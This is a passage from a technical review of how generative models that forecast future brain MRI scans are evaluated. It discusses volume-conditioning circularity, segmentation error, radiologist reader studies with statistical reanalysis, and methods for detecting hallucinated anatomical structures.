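BrLP's ControlNet learns to generate a brain that matches the regional volumes SynthSeg measured in the real follow-up scan. In testing, it receives the auxiliary model's predicted volumes instead, and SynthSeg measures the volumes in the generated scan. The hippocampus is therefore evaluated on the same quantity that the model was conditioned to produce.

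The hippocampal error is still meaningful. The model never sees the real future volume at test time, so a low error is a successful prediction. But that success is largely due to the auxiliary model, and a correct volume is weak evidence that the rest of the image is right. In a test by Puglisi and colleagues on people with several earlier scans, adding the auxiliary model lowered the error by 28% for the hippocampus (from 0.029 to 0.021), 26% for the ventricles and 17% for the amygdala. The error for the thalamus, whose volume the auxiliary model does not supply, stayed at 0.031.

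A study of alcohol use disorder has a more serious version of the problem. Li and colleagues wanted to show that generated scans can reproduce subtle effects of disease on the cortex. They trained a statistical model to predict how a diagnosis changes the volumes of cortical regions, then converted the predicted volumes into masks (three-dimensional outlines of each region) for the image generator to follow. They then measured the generated brains and found significant differences between patients and controls in the same five regions as a published study of the same people, and no difference in the sixth. They call this a milestone for the use of synthetic MRI in neuroscience.

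The volume model had learned the differences from real participants in that study, though not from the people it was tested on. Finding the differences again in the images shows that the generator follows its masks closely enough to preserve them. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the generator discovered how the disease changes the brain. When Li and colleagues removed the masks and supplied only the diagnosis, comparisons between real controls and the same people regenerated as patients no longer showed the effect in any of the five regions, so the effect had come from the masks. They also found no significant difference between real and generated brains with the same diagnosis, but this is weak evidence that the two match, since a test can fail to detect a difference that exists.

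Training can also force shrinkage directly. Ravi and colleagues penalised 4D-DANI-Net whenever a point in the brain grew brighter with age, because falling brightness in their scans stands for loss of tissue. Another penalty compared each region with the decline predicted by a regression, which they trained only on visits where the region's brightness had not risen. A model trained this way will show decline in almost anyone, so only the amount and location of the shrinkage can be evidence that it learned how brains age. The penalties cut the error by 39% for the ventricles, but by only 6% for the left hippocampus and not at all for the right.

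The usual reply is to score structures for which the model was given no volumes. Puglisi and colleagues left the thalamus and cerebrospinal fluid out of BrLP's conditioning for this purpose, and report that its lead over other models was about as large on these structures as on the conditioned ones. BrLP's thalamus error was 0.029%, lower than that of either competing single-scan model, and no volume target can explain this. These results are a fair answer to the objection that BrLP only copies the volumes it is given.

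Fluid and thalamus volumes are a weaker test of whether the model predicted the disease correctly. The fluid is not fully independent of the conditioning, because it fills the space that shrinking tissue leaves, and BrLP receives volumes for the cortex and white matter. Consistent with this, the auxiliary model lowered the fluid error by 10%. The thalamus is more independent, but it changes less than the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, so a copy of the baseline scan would probably do well on it too. In the swapped-diagnosis experiment, the thalamus error was no higher under the wrong label, so a low error can show that the anatomy was preserved but not that the disease was modelled correctly.

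The comparison with CounterSynth also depends on the test. CounterSynth's thalamus error was 0.127% in Puglisi and colleagues' test, more than four times BrLP's, but only 0.039% in Wan and colleagues' test, close to BrLP's 0.035%. The thalamus is not among BrLP's five conditioned regions, so its auxiliary module does not optimise thalamus volume, and Wan and colleagues are wrong to explain BrLP's good thalamus result that way. A better test would withhold the volume of a structure that Alzheimer's disease strongly affects, for example by training BrLP without hippocampal volume and then scoring the hippocampus.

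### Errors in the segmentation itself

Segmentation software gives slightly different volumes for two scans of the same unchanged brain, and this limits how low any volume error can go. Suppose the software's random error on one scan has a standard deviation of $s$. Even for a perfect forecast, the two measured volumes then differ, by an average of

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s.$$

If $s$ were 0.01% of brain volume, a perfect model would still have a measured error of 0.011%, which is two-thirds of BrLP's error in healthy people. Researchers can estimate $s$ for their own software by segmenting pairs of scans taken on the same day. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether a model with an error of 0.017% has much room to improve.

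Using the same program on both scans removes errors that it makes consistently. If SynthSeg always includes a little neighbouring tissue in the hippocampus, the excess cancels in the subtraction. The errors don't cancel when generated images differ systematically from real ones, and compression makes them differ. Wan and colleagues passed real baseline scans through an autoencoder, without any forecasting, and compared the volumes before and after. Grey matter volume was off by 3.4% on average and fluid by 18.5%. A patient's whole brain shrinks by about 1.3% a year, so the grey matter error from compression alone was larger than two years of whole-brain shrinkage.

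Wan and colleagues reduced these errors to 1.2% and 4.3% by adding a training penalty for mismatches between the tissue labels of the original and rebuilt scans. But a generator trained against one segmentation program can learn to produce images that the program labels correctly even when the anatomy is wrong. To guard against this, they trained with WarpSeg and measured the results with SynthSeg. BrLP used SynthSeg for both its training volumes and its final measurements, so running a second segmentation program on the same forecasts would be a simple and useful check.

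Discarding scans that the software handles poorly can also affect the result. When Ravi and colleagues tested their model on a new cohort, they excluded all scans on which alignment or segmentation had failed. Li and colleagues compared only generators whose images scored at least as well as real scans on FreeSurfer's quality control. Both choices are reasonable for getting usable volumes, but images that the software can't process are likely to be among the worst, so the number of exclusions should be reported with the average error.

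A harder problem arises when the software measures an image that it should reject. Segmentation networks are trained on normal heads and designed to cope with noise, blur and unfamiliar contrast. If part of the hippocampus is missing or smeared in a generated scan, the network may still label a hippocampus of normal size and position. If it pulls every measurement 30% of the way towards the normal value, a real error of 1 mL appears as 0.7 mL, and the forecast looks more accurate than it is. Researchers could measure this effect by removing a known amount of hippocampal tissue from real scans and checking how much of the loss the software reports. Even software that passed this test would measure only volume, so a hippocampus with the correct volume but the wrong internal structure would still have an error of zero.

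## What radiologists and neurologists can judge

Segmentation software may report a normal volume for a hippocampus that is partly missing, whereas a radiologist would probably notice the gap. Researchers therefore also ask doctors to look at generated scans. Doctors can judge realism and anatomical plausibility well, but they can't tell from a forecast whether the person's brain will change that way.

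### Kinds of reader study

In a visual Turing test, readers try to tell generated images from real ones. Some researchers show one image at a time, and others show a real and a generated image side by side. The score expected from guessing depends on the design. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), neuroradiologists and spine surgeons had to find one real neck X-ray among three generated ones, so a guess would be right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

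In structured ratings, readers score separate qualities, such as anatomy or sharpness, on a fixed scale. The pilot study *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?* (2026) combined ratings with a choice. For each of 50 patients, one expert saw two generated prostate scans, one made with the patient's clinical details and one without, and chose the more plausible.

In a diagnosis test, readers interpret the image as they would in a clinic, and researchers compare their answers with the known diagnosis. Eye tracking records where readers look and for how long, which may reveal hesitation that isn't evident in their answers.

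Some published clinical evaluations are much less formal. The clinical evaluation section of *AD-DAE*, a forecasting model for Alzheimer's disease, gives one expert's opinion and no scores. The expert thought that the widening ventricles and shrinking hippocampus looked faithful and that the thinning of the cortex was less pronounced.

### The 4D-DANI-Net survey

Ravi and colleagues ran the main reader study of forecast brain scans, a survey on 4D-DANI-Net. They recruited 21 readers with an average of nine years' experience and chose 22 people at random from their test set. For each person, a web page showed the baseline scan above the real follow-up scan and the forecast for the same date, which were labelled A and B in random order. The page also gave the person's age at both scans and the diagnosis at baseline. Readers had to pick out the generated scan, mark any visible flaws, give a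 diagnosis for both images and rate their confidence.

| Readers | Number | Picked out the generated scan |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologists | 4 | 76.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 4 | 68.0% |
| Neuroimaging experts | 10 | 54.6% |
| Medical imaging researchers | 3 | 45.4% |
| All | 21 | 59.3% |

Ravi and colleagues conclude that the images are not easy to tell apart, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. They add that experienced neurologists and neuroradiologists did reasonably well.

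The 21 readers scored 59.3% overall across 462 judgements, which is clearly better than guessing. If they had guessed every time, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points, so their score is four standard errors above chance.

That calculation treats the judgements as independent, but some readers were consistently better than others. If the spreads that Ravi and colleagues report for each group are standard deviations, individual scores varied by about 17 points around the average, while guessing on 22 pairs would produce a spread of 11 points. Counting each reader as a single observation raises the standard error to about 3.7 points and puts the result 2.5 standard errors above chance, which is still unlikely to be luck. All the readers also saw the same 22 pairs, so a few poor forecasts could have raised everyone's score.

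The average also depends on who took part. Thirteen of the 21 readers were neither neurologists nor neuroradiologists, and they did little better than chance. The eight specialists averaged 72%, and the best reader was right in 19 of 22 cases.

Readers noted at least one flaw in 49.6% of the generated scans and 30.5% of the real ones. Without the figure for real scans, one might blame the generator for every flaw. Most flaws were minor. Readers marked slight noise or texture problems in 31.6% of the generated scans, small structural differences in 29.3%, and major structural differences in only 1.9%. These marks may also depend on readers' guesses about which scans were generated, since a reader who had decided that a scan was generated had a reason to find fault with it.

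Readers in the survey gave the correct diagnosis for 57.9% of the generated scans and 56.8% of the real ones, and Ravi and colleagues call the two "diagnostically indistinguishable". But the web page showed the baseline diagnosis, which was still correct at follow-up for 19 of the 22 people. A reader who always repeated the baseline diagnosis would have scored 86% on both sets of images without looking at them.

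The readers did much worse than that. To score 57%, they must on average have rejected a correct diagnosis in at least six of the 19 unchanged cases. Even the real scans were evidently a poor guide to diagnosis in this task, so a forecast could have lost much of the evidence of disease and still matched the real scan's score.

The sample is also too small to show that the two scores are equal. Even if the judgements were independent, the true difference could be from about 5 points in favour of the real scans to 7 points in favour of the generated ones. Only three people changed diagnosis, so only 63 of the 462 judgements tested whether a forecast shows someone moving to a new stage of disease. A better test would hide the baseline diagnosis, include more people who changed, and show some readers the baseline scan instead of the forecast. If those readers diagnosed just as accurately, the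 match between real and generated scans would not be evidence that the forecast is accurate.

### Larger tests on X-rays

Newer reader studies are larger, but most of them use X-rays. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called GazeVal to test RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from written radiology reports. A radiologist first removed generated images with obvious faults, and the researchers then mixed 30 of the remaining images with 30 real ones. Sixteen radiologists described the findings in each X-ray without knowing that any were generated. About ten days later, they viewed the images again and labeled each one real or generated.

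Individually, the sixteen readers correctly labelled 86% of the real images and 74% of the generated ones. The paper's headline figure of almost 97% comes from a majority vote of all sixteen. A majority vote would correctly label about 97% of generated images even if each reader, judging independently, recognised only 74% of them. Usually only one or two readers assess a patient's scan, so the individual figures are more relevant to a clinic.

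A camera tracked the radiologists' eyes. They spent about 28 seconds diagnosing a real X-ray and 30 seconds diagnosing a generated one, and looked at almost the same share of each (86% and 87%). Their longest and shortest pauses fell in different places on real and generated images, while their first and last pauses fell in more similar places. Wong and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how radiologists examine generated images. But the real and generated X-rays showed different patients, and the pauses might differ just as much between two sets of real X-rays. The task had a clearer effect than the type of image. When looking for fakes, the radiologists spent about 8 seconds on each X-ray and looked at 76% of it.

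In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, 2026), Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries. One image set had 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model. Another had real chest X-rays and images generated by RoentGen. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the GPT-4o set without knowing its purpose. When they were then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) suspected AI images. EMJ's *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always* reports this correctly, but the figure is easy to misread as the share of fakes the radiologists caught.

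Once they knew that some images were generated, the radiologists averaged 75% on the GPT-4o set (95% interval 68 to 81%) and 70% on the RoentGen set (62 to 78%). Individual scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the publisher's announcement of the study, years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better. The generated images often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs. Scans from a forecasting model that averages many runs, as BrLP does, might be recognizable for similar reasons.

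Radiologists' diagnoses in both studies were about as accurate on generated images as on real ones. Wong and colleagues found 59% agreement with the original reports for generated X-rays and 55% for real ones. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports about 92% accuracy for both in the study by Tordjman and colleagues. This is good evidence that generated images can show recognisable disease, but not that a model can predict it. RoentGen receives a report that names the disease, so a radiologist who finds it in the image confirms only that the model followed the report. 4D-DANI-Net also receives a diagnosis as an input, so a doctor who reads the same diagnosis from its forecast adds little evidence of prediction.

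### What a score near chance means

A visual Turing test with few images can easily miss a real difference. In *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026), five readers each judged 20 pairs of real and simulated neck scans. They were right 54 times out of 100, which does not differ significantly from chance, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 63%. The researchers rightly conclude only that readers detected no gross discrepancy.

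If readers' true accuracy is 60%, a test with 100 judgements would fail to distinguish it from guessing more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 200 independent judgements, or about 780 if the true accuracy is 55%. Judgements by the same reader are correlated, so a real test needs more.

Researchers who want to show that two sets of images are equally realistic should set a margin beforehand and test whether the difference falls within it. *High-Fidelity Synthesis of Temporomandibular Joint Cone-Beam Computed Tomography Images* did this for scans of the jaw joint. The margin was one point, and the generated images scored no more than that below the real ones. But only two dentists took part, so the result may not hold for other dentists.

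Readers can also score near 50% by giving the same answer most of the time. If half the images are real, a reader who calls every image real is right 50% of the time, however bad the generated images are. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged 150 real and generated brain scans and were right 49% and 52% of the time, but they labelled more than 80% of the scans real.

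Signal detection theory separates the habit from the ability. Let $H$ be the share of generated images that a reader calls generated, and $F$ the share of real images that the reader wrongly calls generated. The sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A reader who can't tell the images apart has $H = F$ and a $d'$ of zero, whatever the habit. When the images come in pairs and the reader is right a proportion $p$ of the time, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This puts different designs on one scale, though the group values are approximate because they come from averages over readers.

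| Test | Design | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast brain scans, all 21 readers | Pairs | 59.3% | 0.33 |
| Forecast brain scans, neurologists | Pairs | 76.4% | 1.02 |
| Simulated neck scans | Pairs | 54% | 0.14 |
| Chest X-rays in GazeVal | One at a time | 80% | 1.72 |
| Brain scans, neuroradiologist 1 | One at a time | 48.7% | −0.10 |
| Brain scans, neuroradiologist 2 | One at a time | 52.0% | 0.15 |

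The two neuroradiologists could not tell the scans apart, but their accuracy alone would not have proved it. The neurologists' 76% in the 4D-DANI-Net survey corresponds to only about 70% on single images, because comparing two images is easier than judging one.

A score also depends on what readers know about generated images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists who had never heard of generative adversarial networks judged images of blood flow in the heart muscle. They did no better than chance at first, but their accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, did not tell their four radiologists what share of the images were generated, so that they couldn't adjust their answers to match it. Readers who can't tell a forecast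 from a real scan today may be able to after seeing a few hundred forecasts.

### Rating anatomy, disease and image quality separately

Asking radiologists only whether an image is real or generated doesn't show what is wrong with it. Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, published by the optics society SPIE, propose that radiologists score how faithful the anatomy is, how plausible the disease is, and how good the image is overall. They applied this method to generated chest X-rays for 50 patients and MRI scans for 20 patients with brain tumours.

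The study's two models, one for X-rays and one for MRI, scored 3.5 to 3.7 out of 4 for anatomy, 3.3 to 3.7 out of 4 for disease and 1.8 to 2.0 out of 2 for image quality. Older models often produced believable images with the wrong anatomy or disease, which a single score for realism would have hidden. The MRI model's average SSIM on the brain scans was only 0.33, so images with a low SSIM can still receive high ratings.

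Ratings this close to the top of a short scale leave little room to tell good models apart. The same readers also need to rate real images for comparison, without knowing which are real, because readers in the 4D-DANI-Net survey found flaws in real scans.

Generated images can match real ones on the features that readers rate and still be distinguishable from them. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two breast radiology fellows rated 130 real and 130 generated images. Their descriptions of lesion shape did not differ significantly between the two sets, but they could still tell real images from generated ones better than chance.

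For a forecast, these scales could include a fourth score for disease consistency. A neurologist who has the baseline scan and knows how much time has passed can judge whether the ventricles have widened by a plausible amount and whether the atrophy is in the expected places. The neurologist would also notice if the hippocampus had visibly grown.

### What a reader cannot see

Training does not enable a doctor to see a patient's future scan in the present one. The 72-year-old woman's hippocampi, for example, shrank more slowly than forecast. A neurologist shown the forecast scan beside her real follow-up scan, as in the 4D-DANI-Net survey, might still find both believable.

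A similar failure occurred with breast scans. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) generated the images that a contrast dye would have produced, and four radiologists compared them with the real ones. One generated image was rated indistinguishable from the real one, although its tumour was the wrong size and in the wrong position.

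The size of the error in the woman's forecast would also be hard to see. Her hippocampi measured 5.7 mL in the real follow-up scan and 5.0 mL in the forecast. If the shape stays the same, a volume 12% smaller is about 4% narrower in each direction, since $0.88^{1/3} \approx 0.96$. For a part of the hippocampus 10 mm across, that is about 0.4 mm, less than the 1 mm between points in a standard research scan. A typical patient's loss of 4.66% over one year would narrow it by less than 0.2 mm.

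The differences between competing models are even smaller. In *AD-DAE*'s test data, the hippocampus shrank by an average of 9.1% between the real scans, 9.3% in the model's own forecasts and 12.2% in BrLP's. The difference between the real shrinkage and BrLP's forecast is about 0.1 mm in a width of 10 mm. A reader could not rank these models by looking at the hippocampus, but software can at least measure the difference over many people.

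A study of synthetic MRI shows how large an error can get past a visual check. In *Deep learning-based synthetic brain MRI for the assessment of regional atrophy patterns*, Riedel, Schramm and colleagues (2026) used a program called SynthSR to make T1-weighted scans from the participants' routine MRI scans of other types. They did not forecast future scans. The participants were ten patients with Alzheimer's disease, ten with frontotemporal dementia and ten healthy people. The study had no formal reader test, but a neuroradiology resident checked the quality of the scans and looked over every segmentation, and the team excluded the ones that failed.

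The remaining images still had the wrong volumes. In patients with Alzheimer's disease, the whole brain averaged 1,063 mL in the real T1-weighted scans and between 1,184 and 1,232 mL in the synthetic ones. Even the smallest excess, 121 mL, is more brain volume than a typical patient loses in eight years. Hippocampal volume did not differ significantly between real and synthetic scans in either patient group. For people with frontotemporal dementia, software estimated the average probability of the disease at 83% from real scans and between 23% and 27% from synthetic ones.

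Riedel and colleagues point to blurred tissue boundaries in the synthetic images as a likely cause. A careful reader could see the blur but could not tell by eye that it had added more than 100 mL. The researchers did not test how a radiologist would have diagnosed the same scans.

Doctors can miss atrophy in real scans too. *Diffusion Bridge Networks Simulate Clinical-grade PET from MRI for Dementia Diagnostics* (Li, Buchert and colleagues, 2025) describes SiM2P, a model trained to turn an MRI scan into a simulated PET scan, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses. Two neuroradiologists read the MRI scans and two nuclear medicine physicians read the simulated PET scans, both without the patients' clinical data. They chose between Alzheimer's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia and no dementia.

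The neuroradiologists were right in 75.0% of readings and the nuclear medicine physicians in 84.7%. Both nuclear medicine physicians correctly diagnosed seven people with Alzheimer's disease whom the neuroradiologists had judged healthy. The simulated PET scan contains no new measurement, so the signs of disease that the neuroradiologists missed must have been in the MRI scan or in the few other facts the model received, such as age. The comparison is imperfect because different doctors read the two kinds of image, and some may have been better at the task. But it is a much stronger test of diagnosis than the 4D-DANI-Net survey, because readers could not copy an answer from the screen.

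### Agreement between readers, and what they cost

If two doctors give the same image different ratings, the result of a study depends on whom the researchers asked. The usual measure of agreement is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often readers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers each call 90% of images real. They would agree on 82% of images by chance, so actual agreement on 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

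The four radiologists in the breast study by Joshi and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.43 at best, and close to zero on graded scales. In the SiM2P study, where readers named a disease, kappa was 0.60 for MRI and 0.83 for simulated PET. Readers seem to agree more on clearly defined diagnoses than on image quality.

But raters can agree closely and still be wrong. The two neuroradiologists who could not recognise generated brain scans had an intraclass correlation (a similar measure of agreement, up to 1) of 0.85. They suspected many of the same scans, but were no more likely to suspect a generated scan than a real one.

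Reader studies also take a lot of expert time. At the speeds that Wong and colleagues recorded, one radiologist needs about 38 minutes to diagnose and then label 60 chest X-rays, so sixteen radiologists need about ten hours in total. They warn that a session of 60 images may tire readers and affect their judgement. A brain scan has a hundred or more slices to look through. If each of the 462 cases in the 4D-DANI-Net survey took three minutes, the readers spent about 23 hours in total on one version of one model, and a new version would need a new study.

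Few studies record both an image-similarity score and a reader's assessment of the same data, though both are needed to show whether the score can stand in for a doctor's opinion. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 263 studies of software that builds brain images from faster scans and found only 18 that recorded both. Among studies of generative models, 11.3% used readers. These are minimum figures, because the review counted only what the reviewers could find in the records.

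Radiologists' and neurologists' time is probably best spent on faults that software detects poorly. Researchers could use volume measurements to rank a model's forecasts and send radiologists the most unusual ones, mixed with a random sample and some real scans, without saying which is which. They could then estimate how common serious faults are from the random sample and see how bad they get from the unusual cases.

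## Structures that are invented, lost or misplaced

A generated scan can contain a fold of cortex, a lesion or a stretch of healthy tissue that the person does not have. These errors, called hallucinations, are hard to catch because the false part can look as real as the rest. *CHEM* (2025), which proposes a way to measure them, reports that the field has no agreed framework for detecting or quantifying them. Studies also define hallucinations differently, which affects how many they find.

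### What counts as a hallucinated structure

Most definitions of hallucination come from image restoration, in which software recovers a clean image from incomplete or noisy measurements. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) counts content in a restored image as a hallucination if the software introduced or greatly strengthened it, it looks like meaningful structure rather than noise, and the measurements don't justify it as a faithful picture of the real object. Blur, missing texture and small brightness errors lower image quality but don't count as hallucinations.

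*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" only for realistic false abnormalities. It calls the omission of a real lesion an "illusion" and an implausible extra organ a "delusion". *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, also counts the removal of real structures as hallucination. This broader usage suits brain forecasting better, because a forecast that erases the scar of an old stroke is as wrong about the person as one that adds a scar.

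Forecasting has a further difficulty, which is that the brain really does change between scans. A difference between the forecast and the baseline scan may therefore be correct, and a difference from the follow-up scan may only mean that the model predicted too much or too little change. In a forecast for the 72-year-old woman, the possible errors might look like this:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
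| Noise | Grain obscures the edge of the hippocampus |
| Blur or lost detail | A narrow groove in the cortex fades to grey |
| Wrong amount of change | The hippocampi have a normal shape but are 0.7 mL too small |
| Invented structure | A sharp extra fold appears in the temporal lobe |
| Lost structure | Healthy-looking white matter replaces the scar of an old stroke |
| Misplaced structure | A sharp ventricle wall cuts through neighbouring tissue |

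The baseline scan alone can reveal some of these errors. An adult's cortical folds are stable, so a fold that is absent at age 72 will not appear by 76. A small stroke could occur in those four years, so only the follow-up scan can show whether a forecast that includes one is correct.

### Where false structures come from

Compression removes detail that the decoder then has to replace. BrLP compresses a scan to a grid of 16 × 20 × 16 positions with three numbers at each. Each position stands for about 420 points of the scan, a cube of brain roughly 11 mm across. The cortex is only 2 to 4 mm thick, so one cube can hold both sides of a groove and the fluid between them. Three numbers can't record the exact course of that groove, even when combined with those from neighbouring positions, so the decoder fills it in from what it learned about typical brains.

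A decoder trained only to minimise squared error draws a blend of the possible grooves, which looks blurred. Adversarial training penalises blur, so the decoder learns to draw one sharp groove, which may be the wrong one. In *CLIMB*, Dao, Taqiyuddin and colleagues (2026) attribute the overly smooth images of many forecasting models to the random noise that the usual type of autoencoder adds to its codes during training. When they replaced it with an autoencoder that adds no noise, LPIPS, which compares images by their network features and is better when lower, fell from 0.108 to 0.059, but SSIM rose only from 0.939 to 0.943. Neither score shows whether the sharper detail belongs to the person in the scan. Dao and colleagues warn that SSIM and MSE are not enough and that radiologists or neurologists should check the images.

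Rare features tend to disappear. Suppose 2% of the brains in the training data have a stroke scar in a certain place, and the compressed code of one patient's scan is ten times as likely to come from a brain with the scar as from one without it. The probability that the patient has the scar, given the code, is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 10}{0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 0.17.$$

Even a decoder that drew scars exactly as often as the evidence supports would omit this one five times in six. The example is realistic for models trained on ADNI, which excludes people with other major neurological diseases. *RODS* (2025) cites earlier work showing that diffusion models trained mainly on healthy people may erase tumours. Ravi and colleagues found a similar problem with age: 4D-DANI-Net produced blurred scans for people aged 60 to 62 because the training data included few people of that age.

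The same pull towards the training data can add signs of disease to a scan. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* lists as one cause of hallucination training that rewards a generator for matching the overall distribution of real images. For example, if half the real images show wide ventricles, a generator can score well by widening the ventricles in half of its outputs, even in the wrong people.

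### Taking 4D-DANI-Net apart

The clearest demonstration of these causes in brain forecasting comes from Ravi and colleagues, who removed parts of 4D-DANI-Net and looked at what went wrong. The system uses 95 separate networks, each forecasting one horizontal slice of the brain. If one network trains badly, its slice won't fit the slices above and below it.

Three parts of the system correct for this design. First, a schedule that Ravi and colleagues call training consistency trains every network mainly to reproduce the scan before it learns how brains decline, so that all 95 reach compatible solutions. Second, the system averages each slice with its two nearest neighbours on either side, which smooths the joins but removes detail, and a super-resolution network then restores sharpness. Third, before forecasting, the system trains for another 50 rounds on the person's own baseline scan, which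 is called transfer learning.

The table combines the faults visible in the images with the average volume errors, as a percentage of total brain volume.

| Part removed | Visible fault | Ventricle error | Grey matter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fewest faults | 0.257 | 0.829 |
| Training consistency | False structures | 0.250 | 0.921 |
| Super-resolution | Overly smooth, with anatomical detail missing | 1.236 | 1.761 |
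| Training consistency and super-resolution | Breaks between slices | 1.284 | 1.784 |
| Transfer learning | Ventricles too large | 0.347 | 2.860 |

Without training consistency, breaks appeared in side and front views, which cut across the separately generated slices. Adding super-resolution turned these breaks into false structures. The super-resolution network had learned from pairs of smoothed and real scans that a faint edge usually marks a real boundary, so it probably also sharpened faint edges caused by mismatches between slices.

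Ravi and colleagues attribute the oversized ventricles to a different cause. Without extra training on the person's own scan, the networks had less information about that person's anatomy.

The volume errors did not reveal the false structures. The version that produced these structures had a slightly lower ventricle error than the complete system and the same hippocampal error. A model could therefore pass a volume check and still generate false structures.

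There is little evidence on the images themselves. Ravi and colleagues show scans of three people and do not count the false structures in the rest of the test set. Their reader survey used only the complete system. Readers marked "unrealistic artefacts" in 2.6% of the generated scans and rated all of these artefacts minor.

### Searching for false structures

SSIM, like FID, dilutes a local error. A false structure of 20 × 20 points covers 0.6% of a slice of 256 × 256 points. If SSIM falls from 0.9 to 0.3 inside it, the average for the slice falls by less than 0.004. A slight blur that lowers SSIM by 0.01 everywhere lowers the average more, although it adds no false structure.

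In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) show examples in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all gave better scores to hallucinated images than to slightly blurred but correct ones. To test such scores on a larger scale, they planted false structures in brain MRI. They degraded 1,450 high-quality slices to imitate a low-field scanner, then restored them with a diffusion model. In one to three small patches per slice, they pushed the restoration away from the true anatomy while the model kept it realistic. Inside those patches, the overlap between the restored and true tissue labels fell from 0.86 to 0.36. FID rose only from 0.32 to between 0.36 and 0.43.

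Two experts tried to tell images with planted faults from ordinary restorations and were right 50.5% of the time. Both sets came from the same diffusion model, so the result shows only that the planted faults stood out no more than the model's usual flaws, not that either set would pass for real scans. Experts also disagreed about where hallucinations were, with a kappa of only 0.30 when two of them marked suspect patches in 50 images.

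Kim and colleagues planted two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the measured data, while extrinsic ones fit the data but are wrong. The average mismatch with the measurements was 0.039 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.006 for ordinary restorations and 0.003 for extrinsic hallucinations. A check against the measurements would therefore catch intrinsic hallucinations but miss extrinsic ones. A forecast has no measurements of the future brain, so until the follow-up scan is available, software can check it only against the baseline scan.

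When a reference image is available, comparing small patches can reduce dilution. Kim and colleagues' score, SHAFE, compares patches using neural network features and gives more weight to suspicious ones. It improved detection by 0.25 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and cut the share of missed hallucinations by 24 percentage points.

Kc and colleagues compare patches by how coarse or fine their patterns are. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different spatial frequencies, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high ones for fine detail. For a generated patch with transform $\hat{f}_1$ and a reference patch with transform $\hat{f}_2$, the Fourier ring correlation at frequency $q$ is

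$$\mathrm{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum \hat{f}_1 \hat{f}_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum |\hat{f}_1|^2 \sum |\hat{f}_2|^2}},$$

where the sums run over all patterns of that frequency, in every direction, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Even two real scans of the same object disagree at the highest frequencies, because noise dominates there. The method, sFRC, therefore finds the frequency at which the correlation first drops below a set level. If the drop comes too early, while the patterns are still fairly coarse, it flags the patch.

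The main test used a network that sharpened CT slices with a quarter of the normal resolution in each direction. In one example, the network drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. It had been trained on smooth-looking CT images of six patients. Kc and colleagues tested it on another patient's images, processed once to look smooth like the training images and once to look sharper. Each set had 12,032 patches, and sFRC flagged 3.7% of them in the smooth set and 6.5% in the sharper set.

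These figures count suspected patches and depend on a threshold that the researchers tuned on five images from the same patient. sFRC also missed visible hallucinations in some slices, though it flagged the same regions a few slices further on. Users should therefore run it on the whole scan.

Kc and colleagues also applied sFRC to brain MRI, but it could raise many false alarms on forecasts that get atrophy slightly wrong. With their MRI settings, it would flag an otherwise perfect patch that was just over 1 mm out of place, assuming that the patch's patterns have no dominant direction. Researchers could first warp the forecast smoothly onto the follow-up scan, which would correct most errors in position and in the amount of atrophy, and then search for the remaining differences.

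Detection is harder without a reference. Xia and colleagues describe a method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of trusted training images, but the features come from the generating model, so scores can't be compared between models. Kim and colleagues trained detectors on their planted faults and report that the detectors also worked on real restoration failures. Experts can't fully replace a reference either, because even experienced readers may be misled, as Xia and colleagues warn. They show a PET scan generated from MRI with falsely high sugar use in the temporoparietal region. Low sugar use there is a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease, so the error could hide the disease.

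### Warping the person's own scan

Deformation models avoid much of the problem by moving existing tissue instead of drawing new tissue. *4DLoG*, which forecasts three later scans from one baseline scan, generates a velocity field $v$ that gives a direction and speed for every point in the brain. Following these velocities from time 0 to 1 gives the warp $\phi$:

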